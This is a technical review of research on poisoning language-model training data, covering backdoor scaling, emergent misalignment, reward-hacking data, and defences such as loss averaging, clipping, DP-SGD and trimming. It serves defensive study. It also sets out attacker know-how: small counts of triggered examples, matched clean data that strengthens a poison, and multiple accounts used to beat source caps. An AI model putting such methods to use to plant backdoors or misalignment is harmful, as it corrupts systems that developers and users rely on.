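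In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tested whether larger models are easier to poison. They fine-tuned 24 open models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters for five epochs on 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were harmful. Larger models generally learned more of the harmful behaviour. The trend was statistically significant for answering harmful requests and for political bias, but not for a backdoor that made models write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year. In one model family, Gemma 2, larger versions were less affected.

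Fu and colleagues found no consistent relationship between model size and attack success. In the Qwen-2.5 family, average attack success rose from 8 per cent at 0.5 billion parameters to 78 per cent at 14 billion, then fell to 54 per cent at 32 billion. In Llama 2, it fell from 67 per cent at 7 billion to 12 per cent at 13 billion. *ToxScreen* (2026), a study on detecting poisoned models, found similar irregularity. Llama-3.1-8B was the model most susceptible to a backdoor that suppressed refusals, but it resisted a backdoor that caused misclassification. The misclassification backdoor worked nearly every time on models of 1 and 4 billion parameters.

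Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) challenge the importance of count more directly in *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*. They fine-tuned models on text that carried a hidden bias in favour of a person, country or religion, with no trigger. With the proportion of poisoned examples held at 40 per cent, training on 2,000 poisoned examples worked as well as training on 4,000.

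| Study | Held fixed | Varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Number of poisoned documents | Model size and clean text, mostly together | Similar success at every size |
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning | Model | Poisoned count and unrelated clean data | Success depended mainly on count |
| Fu and colleagues | Size of the dataset | Count and proportion together | Success rose steeply with both |
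| Bowen and colleagues | Size of the dataset | Model size, and poisoned count from 25 to 100 | Larger models usually learned more |
| Draganov and colleagues | Proportion, at 40 per cent | Count and clean data together | Similar success |

Most of these results are compatible. Bowen and colleagues measured the effect of model size with the data held constant, while the pretraining study gave larger models more data. If larger models learn more from each example and extra clean data slightly dilutes the poison, the two effects could roughly cancel. The results in the first two rows do conflict with the last. Those attacks used a trigger, whereas the hidden bias was meant to appear everywhere.

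Small numbers of poisoned examples also don't suffice for every backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tried to plant harmful agent behaviour during pretraining and tested it after several further stages of training. With 0.1 per cent poison, the backdoor fired at least once in 32 attempts on 20 per cent of prompts. With 0.01 or 0.0005 per cent, it did so on at most 1.4 per cent of prompts. Even 0.0005 per cent is three times the share of poison that made a 13-billion-parameter model write gibberish in Souly and colleagues' experiment. However, each setting had only one run, and Souly and colleagues tested their backdoor straight after pretraining, before any later stage could weaken it.

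### Narrow examples with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It didn't appear when the training code was secure or when the request presented the insecure code as educational.

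Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result and extended it to bad advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 examples in each. Every set of incorrect advice made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while correct advice on the same subjects did not. One model trained on bad car advice suggested that a user who needed money rob a bank. Its training examples were about cars, so an auditor adding up the loss weight of text about crime would have found almost none.

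Wang and colleagues at OpenAI explain this with features inside the model that represent types of character. They found a "toxic persona" feature that became more active after training on bad advice. Strengthening it artificially made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found related features in four open models. The pretraining documents that most resembled these features contained stories about villains and domination. If fine-tuning only has to strengthen a character the model already represents, a narrow dataset can change behaviour on many subjects.

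These experiments don't show that a small fraction of harmful data is enough. In the original study, every fine-tuning example contained insecure code. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect advice, the degree of misalignment depended on the incorrect fraction. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports sharp falls in accuracy and safety for GPT-4o with 10 per cent incorrect data, and severe unreliability once less than half the data was correct. Ten per cent of a large dataset is still far more than a few dozen examples. Most of the data was also synthetic, and with text written by people, Wang and colleagues saw broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned.

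After training on insecure code made a model misaligned, further training on 200 benign examples fully suppressed the misalignment. Benign data worked even when it was unrelated to alignment. However, the model saw no more harmful data after the benign examples.

### Clean data that strengthens a poison

*Homeopathic Learning* reports an experiment in which adding clean data strengthened a poison, whereas in the experiments described above it weakened the poison or made little difference. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in response to prompts containing a particular user name. The lists contained no German. Qwen3-8B never answered in German when fine-tuned on these lists alone. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the first model had written for other users without the instruction, the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B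 answered in German to 72 per cent of prompts with the user name and to none of the prompts without it.

The poison's share of the examples had fallen from 100 per cent to 4.8 per cent. All the responses were short lists of similar length, so its share of the loss weight would have fallen by about the same amount under any of the usual averaging rules. The extra training steps don't explain the result either, because the model produced no German when it was trained on only the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as the largest mixture took. Even 100,000 poisoned lists without clean data gave at most 4 per cent.

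A second experiment used training examples of reward hacking, in which a model games the criterion for grading its work. The poisoned examples carried a prompt that openly asked for this behaviour, and the clean ones carried an ordinary assistant prompt. Each dataset had 970 examples. With all of them poisoned, 6.7 per cent of the model's answers under the special prompt were misaligned, against 4.3 per cent before training. With only 194 (20 per cent) poisoned, the rate was more than twice as high, at 15.7 per cent, even though the poisoned examples were fewer and had a smaller share of the weight. The rate under the ordinary prompt hardly changed.

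The researchers' regression model predicts that the fraction of the trait that appears in response to the trigger will be

$$L=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+q\,n_c)}$$

for $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples. The number $q$ measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the paper's illustrative values, $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give 3 per cent. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises this to 76 per cent, while adding unrelated ones leaves it at 3 per cent.

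In this regression, giving an example a weight of $k$ is the same as including $k$ copies of it, so the formula also applies to reweighting. Suppose there are 5,000 poisoned and 1,000 matched clean examples. With equal weights, $L$ is 37 per cent. If a trainer keeps the total weight the same but splits it evenly between the two groups, the poison's share of the weight falls from 83 to 50 per cent and $L$ rises to 50 per cent. We shouldn't expect closely matching numbers in a language model, but the example shows why a smaller weight share need not mean a weaker backdoor.

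Poisoning still fails when there is enough clean data. With 100,000 clean lists, 500 poisoned ones gave German answers to 18 per cent of triggered prompts by the end of training, but 400 gave none. The regression predicts a gradual decline rather than this sudden drop. With 500 poisoned lists, increasing the clean lists from 50,000 to 200,000 nearly eliminated the effect, apparently because most batches then contained no poisoned lists. The type of clean data also mattered. When the researchers replaced all the clean lists with general instructions, the model never answered in German.

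### Why a few examples can be enough

The best explanation for why the number of poisoned examples matters is that most clean data barely affects what a model does after a rare trigger. Without a trigger, the training data contains both replies that recommend the attacker's hotel and clean replies to similar questions, so adding clean travel replies makes the recommendation rarer. If the recommendation appears only after a trigger, every training example with the trigger recommends the hotel, so the best fit is to recommend it whenever the trigger appears, however much clean data there is. The number of poisoned examples then determines whether the model gets close to this fit before training ends.

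This would explain why proportion mattered for Draganov and colleagues' hidden bias and for emergent misalignment, neither of which needed a trigger. A reader of Draganov and colleagues' post similarly argued that clean data "pushes back" against a general shift but not against a triggered one. This explanation also suggests that an averaging rule changes how often a well-fitted model shows an untriggered behaviour, but mainly changes how quickly the model learns a triggered one. That is an inference, since none of these experiments varied the rule.

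Clean data related to the behaviour can have a large effect, even on a triggered backdoor. Souly and colleagues further trained GPT-3.5-turbo models that had the language-switching backdoor on German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples cut the attack success rate to below 30 per cent, whereas tens of thousands of unrelated examples had barely changed it. The effect of clean data therefore depends on what it has in common with the poisoned data, and Clarke and colleagues found that it can also strengthen a backdoor.

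Surprising tokens are a weaker explanation. They produce larger gradients, but a token's gradient at the output can't exceed 1. If ordinary pretraining tokens average 0.5 and gibberish tokens are close to 1, surprise roughly doubles the poison's share of the summed gradient sizes, but only from 0.00016 to 0.0003 per cent. Surprise isn't necessary either, since the number lists in the German experiment looked much like lists the model would have written anyway. Fu and colleagues found that trigger phrases tended to work better when they didn't fit the surrounding text, probably because a strange phrase is easy to tell apart from ordinary text. This isn't evidence about surprising tokens in the loss, because the triggers were in the prompt, where no loss is computed.

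Repetition over several epochs can add to the effect of a small subset, but it isn't necessary. The pretraining and Llama experiments each made a single pass through the data. Clarke and colleagues compared ten passes through 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists with one pass through ten times as many of each. Two sets of ten-pass runs reached 72 and 77 per cent, and the single-pass runs reached 84 per cent.

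Without clean data in the training set, repetition was a poor substitute for new examples. Gemma-3-4b-it never answered in German after 50 passes through 15,000 poisoned lists. With the same number of exposures from ten passes through 75,000 different lists, the peak rate of German answers averaged 52 per cent across runs. Results from duplicated examples may therefore understate the effect of the same number of distinct examples.

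The optimiser may also amplify rare examples. If a parameter receives a gradient in only one update out of 100, Adam's running average of squared gradients is about a hundredth of what it would be if every update supplied the same gradient. Each gradient then moves the parameter about ten times as far. In practice, clean examples also affect most parameters, so the boost should be smaller. Still, when Clarke and colleagues replaced AdamW with plain gradient descent in the Gemma experiment, the model never answered triggered prompts in German.

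## Experiments on loss weight and resistance to poisoning

The direct way to test whether loss weight affects poisoning is to keep the data fixed and change the loss. In the PoisonForge benchmark, Sun and colleagues did this by comparing completion-only loss with full-sequence loss. They did not compare the token mean with the example mean, and no other published poisoning experiment appears to have done so. Arguments that either rule defends against poisoning therefore rely on algebra and on experiments that changed the weights in other ways.

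### Loss on the prompt

In the benchmark's main task, the model receives a title and writes a poem. Each poisoned poem contains a year, an animal, a place or a person's name that the attacker chose. Sun and colleagues mixed ten such examples with 1,000 clean ones from 20 other tasks and trained for six epochs. They counted how many of 500 new poems contained the attacker's content. Because the clean examples all come from other tasks, the request for a poem works like a trigger, and no clean poems counteract the poisoned ones.

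The table shows mean attack success rates for the three models on which they compared training methods.

| Model | Completion-only loss | Full-sequence loss | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 33.5% | 26.3% | 41.1% | 9.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.3% | 22.5% | 47.9% | 2.9% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 37.1% | 4.4% | 40.3% | 2.1% |
| Average | 38.6% | 17.7% | 43.1% | 4.7% |

Sun and colleagues attribute the benefit of full-sequence loss to dilution, because the prompts contain no poisoned content and learning to predict them takes up part of the gradient. Based on the reported token counts, a poisoned example averages about 300 tokens and a clean one about 168. If 250 and 40 of those are response tokens, the poisoned responses' share of the weight under the token mean falls from 5.9 per cent with completion-only loss to 1.5 per cent with full-sequence loss, which is consistent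 with dilution.

However, the clean responses lose weight by the same factor, so there is still one poisoned response token for every 16 clean ones. Under the example mean, full-sequence loss would even favour the poisoned responses, because responses make up 83 per cent of each poisoned example and only 24 per cent of each clean one. Dilution can still slow learning, because the prompt tokens add their own gradients, which enlarge Adam's denominator and shrink the updates from the responses. But this would slow the learning of clean responses too. Comparing scores on the clean tasks under both losses would show whether full-sequence loss protects a model or only makes it learn less overall.

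The differences between models are also hard to explain by loss weight. All three trained on the same text, so the loss weights changed by nearly the same amount for each, yet attack success fell by 21 per cent for Gemma, 50 per cent for Llama and 88 per cent for Qwen.

### LoRA, full fine-tuning and the learning rate

Full fine-tuning reduced attack success far more than full-sequence loss did. Sun and colleagues again suggest that dilution explains this, because full fine-tuning spreads the update over every parameter while LoRA concentrates it in a small subspace. But they used a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ for LoRA and $10^{-5}$ for full fine-tuning, so the comparison varies both the method and the learning rate. A fair comparison would tune the rate for each method rather than set the two equal, because a step of a given size in LoRA's small matrices affects the model differently from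 a step of that size in the full weights.

Across three models and three general benchmarks, scores moved by an average of 0.4 points under full fine-tuning and 0.8 under LoRA. These small changes are weak evidence that the models learned equally under both methods, because a model that had barely changed would also keep its scores.

The learning rate alone can have a large effect, as Souly and colleagues' language-switching experiment showed. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied emergent misalignment from insecure code. Reducing GPT-4o's learning rate to 3 per cent of its earlier value removed 76.5 per cent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 per cent of the performance on the coding task.

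A low learning rate does not prevent poisoning when there are hundreds of poisoned examples. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced the kind of attack that PoisonForge measures, used a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$ on 52,000 examples. The models mentioned the attacker's brand more often as the poisoned share rose from 1 to 10 per cent.

### Response length and the position of the target word

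Sun and colleagues also varied the length of the poisoned responses, each of which mentioned the attacker's word once. Attack success across all 12 models averaged 33.7 per cent at a nominal 100 words, 26.0 per cent at 500 and 11.4 per cent at 1,000.

The poisoned examples did not lose weight as they grew longer, because length has no effect on an example's weight under the example mean and increases it under the token mean. Sun and colleagues do not state which rule they used, although their training library currently defaults to the token mean. The weight of the attacker's word, however, would fall under either rule. As length increased from 100 to 1,000 words, it would fall tenfold under the example mean. Under the token mean, it would fall only because the extra poisoned tokens increase the total token count, a drop of about a fifth if clean responses average 40 tokens.

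To test whether dilution explained the decline, they fixed the word's position in the poisoned responses and retrained Qwen-2-7B.

| Target | Nominal length | Any position | Near the start | Near the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 100 words | 35.1% | 48.6% | 54.0% |
| Year | 500 words | 4.4% | 53.0% | 35.4% |
| Year | 1,000 words | 13.2% | 45.6% | 32.2% |
| Place | 100 words | 35.3% | 39.8% | 36.0% |
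| Place | 500 words | 16.9% | 34.0% | 26.2% |
| Place | 1,000 words | 15.4% | 55.6% | 43.8% |

If the responses in a row have equal length and one mention each, every averaging rule gives the word the same weight in all three positions. But at 1,000 words, placing the word near the start raised success by 32 points for the year and 40 for the place. When the word was always near the start, success also stopped declining steadily with length. Neither the weight of the examples nor the weight of the word explains these results.

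Consistency is a better explanation. If the word always comes near the opening, all ten examples train the model to write it in similar contexts, so their gradients should point in similar directions. If it can come anywhere, the contexts have less in common, and at any given point most of the responses train the model to write something else.

Success for the year in any position was lower at 500 words than at 1,000, against the general trend, but each setting had only one training run. In the fixed-position runs, outputs with the word contained it 8 to 15 times per 1,000 words, even at the longest setting. One mention in a full-length response at that setting would give a density of 1 per 1,000 words, so the models must have repeated the word or written much less than 1,000 words. If the training responses had the same fault, the runs differed in more than position.

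When the target was a fixed word, mentioning it five times per response instead of once, at the same nominal length, increased success from 26.0 to 57.7 per cent. The extra mentions give the word five times the weight and leave the example's weight about the same. The increase does not necessarily mean that the model learned the association more strongly, because a model that mentions a word more often is also more likely to mention it at least once.

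The effect of length varies across other studies. In *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), on models that fill in hidden tokens, ordinary data poisoning succeeded 1.6 per cent of the time when the attacker's text was one token long and 53 per cent when it was 36 tokens long. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), on poisoning during pretraining, models learned a one-token secret response faster than longer responses.

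### Removing the loss on chosen tokens

Masud and Parvez (2026), in *TAME*, trained small models on 6,849 examples of bad medical advice, a known cause of emergent misalignment. They scored each response token by how much an earlier fine-tuning run had raised its probability, then retrained with zero loss weight on the highest-scoring 40 per cent. The share of misaligned answers fell from 8.6 to 0.4 per cent in a Llama model and from 4.5 to 0.1 per cent in a Qwen model. Masking a random 40 per cent of tokens instead gave rates of 8.0 per cent for Llama and 6.4 per cent for Qwen.

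Both masks removed the same number of tokens, so the difference in results came from which tokens were masked. However, the high-scoring tokens also tended to have large losses, so masking them removed more of the gradient. Masking them also raised the Llama model's perplexity on unseen bad advice from 6.3 to 12.5, which means that the model learned less of the dataset as a whole. Each condition had only one seed. All the training examples were harmful, so a trainer who recognised the problem could have discarded them.

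In *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a mixture of 90,000 ordinary and 22,000 harmful examples. They trained one model on harmful text and another on useful text, and masked the 10 per cent of tokens that the harmful model predicted best relative to the useful one. GPT-4o compared the answers of a model trained on the remaining tokens with those of a model trained on all the tokens, so a score of 50 per cent would be a tie.

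| Method, on Llama-3-8B | Harmful requests (HEx-PHI) | Ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Mask random tokens | 65.0% | 48.0% |
| Discard whole examples (SEAL) | 68.8% | 57.4% |
| Mask the highest-scoring tokens | 87.5% | 68.4% |

The comparison with SEAL may be unfair. About 20 per cent of the examples were harmful, so a method that discards 10 per cent of examples leaves at least half of the harmful ones in place. The test also appears noisy, since random masking should make little difference but scored 65.0 per cent.

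Li and colleagues also tried masking the first five tokens of every response. This improved safety, probably because a response's opening words tend to determine whether the model refuses, but it made the model less useful.

Other methods set such weights during training. *Antibody* (2026) weights each example in a batch to reduce the influence of harmful ones. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) restrains changes to the tokens that matter most for safety. When up to 10 per cent of the data was harmful, it kept the attack success rate at 6 to 9 per cent on one benchmark and 14 to 30 per cent on another, with task accuracy close to that of ordinary fine-tuning.

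All of these methods need some signal that a token or example is harmful, and a poem that mentions Guatemala gives none. A trainer who cannot recognise the poison needs a defence that limits the influence of every example.

### What each averaging rule limits

Suppose an attacker contributes $m$ of the $M$ examples, the software cuts responses off at $L$ tokens, and the clean responses have $T$ supervised tokens in total. For a mean of means, let $K$ be the number of equally weighted groups in an epoch. The largest share of the weight that the attacker can hold is then:

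| Rule | Largest share | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Token mean, whole dataset | $mL/(mL+T)$ | Long responses |
| Example mean | $m/M$ | More examples |
| Mean of means | $m/K$ | Examples that land alone in a group |

The token mean gives a short poisoned reply very little weight, but the weight of a long one is limited only by the cut-off length. The cut-off therefore affects security as well as memory use. The example mean removes the advantage of length, but the trainer still has to control how many examples one contributor can add.

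A mean of means averages the loss over the tokens in each group and then over the groups, so a poisoned example's weight depends on which examples happen to share its group. Suppose a dataset of 1,000 examples is split into 100 groups, and ten of the examples are poisoned replies of ten tokens each. If each poisoned reply shares a group with nine clean responses of 100 tokens each, the ten poisoned replies together have 0.11 per cent of the weight. If each is alone in its group, they have 10 per cent.

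A trainer could combine the token mean's limit on short examples with the example mean's limit on long ones by weighting each example by its length, up to a fixed cap. In a dataset with 990 clean responses of 100 tokens each, a cap of 100 would limit ten poisoned responses to 1 per cent of the total weight if each had 100 tokens or more, and to 0.10 per cent if each had ten. The cap would also reduce the weight of legitimate long responses, which the *LongWriter* experiments suggest need that weight. Nobody appears to have tested this rule against poisoning.

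A small share of the loss weight does not guarantee safety. Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), in *Amulet*, trained Llama-3.2-3B with LoRA to classify film reviews as positive or negative, using 67,349 examples. Each example has one label and therefore one loss, so the token mean and the example mean are the same. With 67 poisoned examples, or 0.1 per cent of the weight, a trigger word produced the attacker's label 98.9 per cent of the time. With six, the rate was 17.4 per cent and varied widely between runs. The example mean's limit on the poisoned examples' weight held exactly but did not prevent the backdoor.

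### Clipping each example's gradient

Per-example clipping limits an example's gradient instead of its weight. If an example's gradient is longer than a limit $C$, the software shrinks it to length $C$ before adding it to the others. Ordinary gradient clipping shrinks the gradient of the whole batch, which leaves each example's share unchanged. Differentially private training, or DP-SGD, clips each example and then adds random noise:

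$$\tilde g=\frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right)+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\right)$$

Here $B$ is the batch size, $g_i$ is the gradient of example $i$, and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. For a privacy budget $\epsilon$, the method guarantees that adding or removing one example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^{\epsilon}$, apart from a small allowance for failure. A smaller $\epsilon$ gives a stronger guarantee but requires more noise.

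Waheed and colleagues repeated their backdoor experiment with DP-SGD, training five models per setting. The table shows attack success.

| Poisoned examples | No defence | $\epsilon=8$ | $\epsilon=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

The defence almost eliminated the backdoor at 67 examples but gave no useful protection at 3,367. It lowered accuracy from a baseline of 95.8 per cent by at most 2.0 points with $\epsilon=8$ and 7.6 points with $\epsilon=1$. As with the example mean, many examples that push in the same direction can still move the model, because the limit applies to each example separately.

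The formal guarantee covers far fewer than 67 examples, so the protection observed at that number is an empirical result. Waheed and colleagues cite a bound under which an attacker must alter at least $\frac{1}{\epsilon}\log\tau$ examples to reduce the defender's margin (a measure of how bad the attack's outcome is for the attacker) by a factor of $\tau$. For a factor of 100, that is 4.6 examples with $\epsilon=1$ and 0.6 with $\epsilon=8$. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) found a similar gap in simpler models, where private training resisted a few poisoned examples and failed against enough of them, but did better than the theory predicted.

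Clipping gradients without adding noise reduces accuracy less than doing both. In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020), clipping alone cut the success of an attack with a single poisoned example from 46.6 to 9.3 per cent in a logistic regression model. But according to *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020), clipping alone gives no formal privacy guarantee, and an attacker who expects it can adapt.

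In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) separated the effects of clipping and noise in four language models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. They measured memorisation instead of poisoning. They repeated private details such as email addresses up to 50 times in the training data and checked whether the models would reproduce them. With ten repetitions, Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 64 per cent of the details after ordinary training and almost none after training with clipping. With 50 repetitions, it reproduced all of them despite clipping. For Gemma-3-1B, clipping raised the reproduction rate at 50 repetitions from 62 to 83 per cent.

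Adding noise with $\epsilon=5$ brought the count to zero in 9,600 attempts, but Llama's accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another fell from 81 per cent with clipping alone to 47 per cent. Guessing would give about 33 per cent. Noor and colleagues used the same learning rate for all three methods, so a rate tuned for private training might have reduced accuracy less. The low accuracy also makes the zero count less impressive, because a model that learns little of its task has less opportunity to memorise anything.

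The drop in performance from DP-SGD varies widely between studies. *Revisiting Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency Trade-offs when Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) reports that it lowered a Gemma model's accuracy on three general benchmarks by 10 to 70 per cent. Waheed and colleagues found smaller drops, but on an easy task with two possible answers. Their experiment does not cover open-ended writing, where an attacker has more options and the model's performance can fall further.

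A clipping limit also caps the absolute length of each example's gradient, but an example's influence depends on how long its gradient is relative to the rest of the batch. Late in training, 63 clean examples might have uncorrelated gradients of length 0.05, whose sum has a length of about 0.4. A poisoned example's gradient, clipped to length 1, would still be two and a half times as long as that sum. Clipping cannot remove such a gradient, although adding noise can hide it.

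### Limits on sources and trimmed losses

A cap on each source's total weight would limit the influence a contributor can gain by supplying many examples. Suppose one contributor supplies ten of 1,000 equally weighted examples and the trainer limits any contributor to 0.2 per cent of the weight. Each of the ten examples then has about a fifth of its normal weight, and adding more would not increase the contributor's total. A cap also stops a contributor from gaining weight when the software splits a conversation into several examples.

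Capping each source's weight is safer than giving every source equal weight, which would let a source with a single example count as much as one with thousands. But a cap depends on knowing which examples come from the same source. An attacker with ten accounts could get ten times the allowed weight, and much fine-tuning data comes from collections that do not record who wrote each example. A trainer may also have a good reason to rely on one large supplier, which would need an exemption.

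Direct evidence for such caps in supervised fine-tuning is lacking. The nearest work is on federated learning, where each participant trains on private data and sends an update to a central server. *SafeLM* (2026) cites earlier work in which clipping partly reduced backdoors in this setting. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) clipped each participant's update and added noise, which clearly lowered performance. But its attacker controls the central server, so its attack results don't test a cap on contributors.

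Trimmed losses discard the most influential examples. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) applies this to training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, where an attacker reverses some of the preferences. The method ranks all $N$ pairs by how much a reversal could change the gradient, removes the top $K$, and trains on the remaining $N-K$. It does not need to identify which pairs the attacker changed. The paper proves a worst-case limit on the attack's effect, but notes that trimming can bias training when there was no attack. The bias disappears only if the removed pairs have the same average gradient as the full dataset.

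That drawback could be greater in supervised fine-tuning, because the model often learns something new from the examples with the largest gradients. Dynamic Fine-Tuning, which did badly in the housing-law experiment, works like a mild form of trimming. If a developer adds a small dataset to instil a value, trimming could remove exactly those examples.

Trimming by loss can also miss poisoned examples. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* measured the perplexity of its training responses with a separate language model. Clean responses scored 3.90, responses that promoted a brand 4.86, and poisoned refusals 3.68. A filter for high-perplexity text would therefore have removed clean responses before the refusals. *Homeopathic Learning* raises the more basic objection that clean examples can help a model learn a backdoor, so scoring each example in isolation can underestimate what a model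 will learn from the whole dataset.

A defence that targets the trigger can work regardless of how many examples are poisoned. Waheed and colleagues tested ONION, which deletes words that a language model scores as out of place, on both the training data and later inputs. Attack success stayed between 6.8 and 8.3 per cent, whether there were six poisoned examples or 3,367, and accuracy fell by about two points. However, the trigger was a meaningless string. The filter would have nothing to delete in PoisonForge, where an ordinary request for a poem can trigger the attack.

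### The missing experiment

An experiment on averaging rules would train models on identical poisoned datasets and change only the rule. It should compare at least the token mean, the example mean and square-root weighting, and test each with poisoned responses that are shorter than the clean ones, the same length and much longer. Switching from the token mean to the example mean gives short poisoned responses more weight and long ones less. If weight drives attack success, the switch should help the attacker when the poisoned responses are short and hurt when they are long. A difference in step size would probably move both results in the same direction.

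The unwanted behaviour should affect the whole response, as its language or tone does, so that a longer response does not also dilute it. One version of the behaviour should have a trigger. Another should appear throughout a task that also has clean examples in the dataset, since the averaging rule may matter more where clean data counteracts the poison.

Every run should use the same batches in the same order, with weights rescaled to average 1 in each batch. Researchers should retune the learning rate for each rule on clean tasks before they measure any attack. Noor and colleagues similarly chose their checkpoints by task performance alone. Measuring attack success at several checkpoints would also let researchers compare models that have learned the clean tasks equally well. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models had on average learned 93 per cent of the insecure-coding task before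 misalignment became statistically detectable, so measuring only at the end could miss a difference in when the effect appears.

The experiments need several seeds because results can vary widely between them. Three of the 12 open models in Schreiber and Goldstein's study became significantly misaligned with one seed but not with the other. In PoisonForge, the standard deviation between seeds was at most 5.6 points for averages over the four kinds of target, but reached 16 points for a single target. By the usual approximation, detecting a difference of $\Delta$ points between two rules takes about $16\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ runs of each, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds. Detecting a ten-point difference would take four or five runs per rule if $\sigma$ is 5 and about 41 if it is 16, so averaging over several targets would take less compute than relying on one.

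Three rules, three lengths, two behaviours and six seeds make 108 runs. Trying four learning rates per rule with two seeds each adds 24. Sun and colleagues report that one of their LoRA runs took about half an hour on a single GPU, so 132 runs of that size would take about 66 GPU-hours, compared with roughly 275 for their benchmark. Further runs could give ten poisoned examples ten times the weight and compare them with 100 different poisoned examples at normal weight. This would test Souly and colleagues' suggestion that a backdoor depends on the number of training steps that contain poison, since changing the averaging rule does not change that number.

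## Influence measurements and what they offer a dataset audit

Influence estimates reflect the model's errors and the direction of each gradient, which weight shares leave out, and they don't require retraining the model for every example. They are less reliable for predicting the effect of actually removing examples, especially small groups.

### The one-step estimate

Take a training example $z$ and a test example $z'$, such as a travel question answered with the attacker's hotel. When the parameters move a small distance, the test loss changes by approximately the dot product of its gradient with that movement. If the trainer uses plain gradient descent with a learning rate of $\eta_t$, and $z$ is the only example in the batch, the movement is $-\eta_t$ times the gradient of $z$. Therefore

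$$\ell(z';\theta_{t+1})-\ell(z';\theta_t)\approx-\eta_t\,\langle\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t),\nabla\ell(z';\theta_t)\rangle$$

Suppose a model has two parameters and is trained with a learning rate of 0.1. If the training gradient is (2, 1) and the test gradient is (1, −1), their dot product is 1, so a step on $z$ lowers the test loss by about 0.1. A positive dot product means the step made the test response more likely.

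TracIn (2020) sums these estimates over a few checkpoints saved during training. In *LESS*, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) adapted it to pick the 5 per cent of a fine-tuning dataset most useful for a target task. They replaced the training gradient with the step Adam would take, and compressed each LoRA gradient to 8,192 numbers. Computing the gradients for about 270,000 examples took 48 hours on one GPU, and selection then took less than a minute.

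The estimate assumes that each step is small and that effects add up. It therefore assigns two copies of an example twice the influence of one, although the model usually learns less from the second. The estimate also treats each step separately and, as Xia and colleagues acknowledge, does not show how the rest of training would have gone without the example.

Estimates also go out of date as the model changes. *ClusterUCB* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared LESS, which selects data once, with a method that selects again at the start of each epoch. Repeated selection averaged 38.0 on four benchmarks, against 36.3 for LESS, though seeing a greater variety of examples may also have helped those models. LESS takes its gradients from a trial run on a random 5 per cent of the data, which makes sense before training, but an auditor needs checkpoints from the run under investigation.

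Influence functions, an older method, aim to estimate the effect of leaving an example out of the whole training run:

$$\mathcal I(z,z')=\nabla\ell(z')^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z)$$

The matrix $H$, called the Hessian, describes how the training loss curves around the final parameters. Replacing it with the identity matrix gives the dot product again. The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum, but *Under the Influence* points out that this rarely happens with neural networks. The Hessian of a language model is also too large to invert, so every practical version uses an approximation.

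### Why dot products select short examples

Xia and colleagues averaged the loss over each response and found that the gradient norm fell as responses grew longer, as expected when token gradients partly cancel.

This affected which data they selected. The table gives the benchmark score of Llama-2-7B after training on each selection, with the average length of the selected data in brackets.

| Target benchmark | Random selection | Dot product | Cosine similarity |
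|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.5 (105) | 47.3 (11) | 50.2 (15) |
| TydiQA, questions in nine languages | 52.7 (105) | 52.3 (20) | 56.2 (44) |
| BBH, reasoning problems | 38.9 (105) | 37.4 (19) | 41.5 (101) |

Cosine similarity divides the dot product of two gradients by their norms, so only their directions affect the score. Selecting data by cosine similarity produced better models on all three benchmarks, while selecting by dot product did worse than random selection on two. Cosine similarity still selected very short examples for MMLU, but MMLU's answers are single letters.

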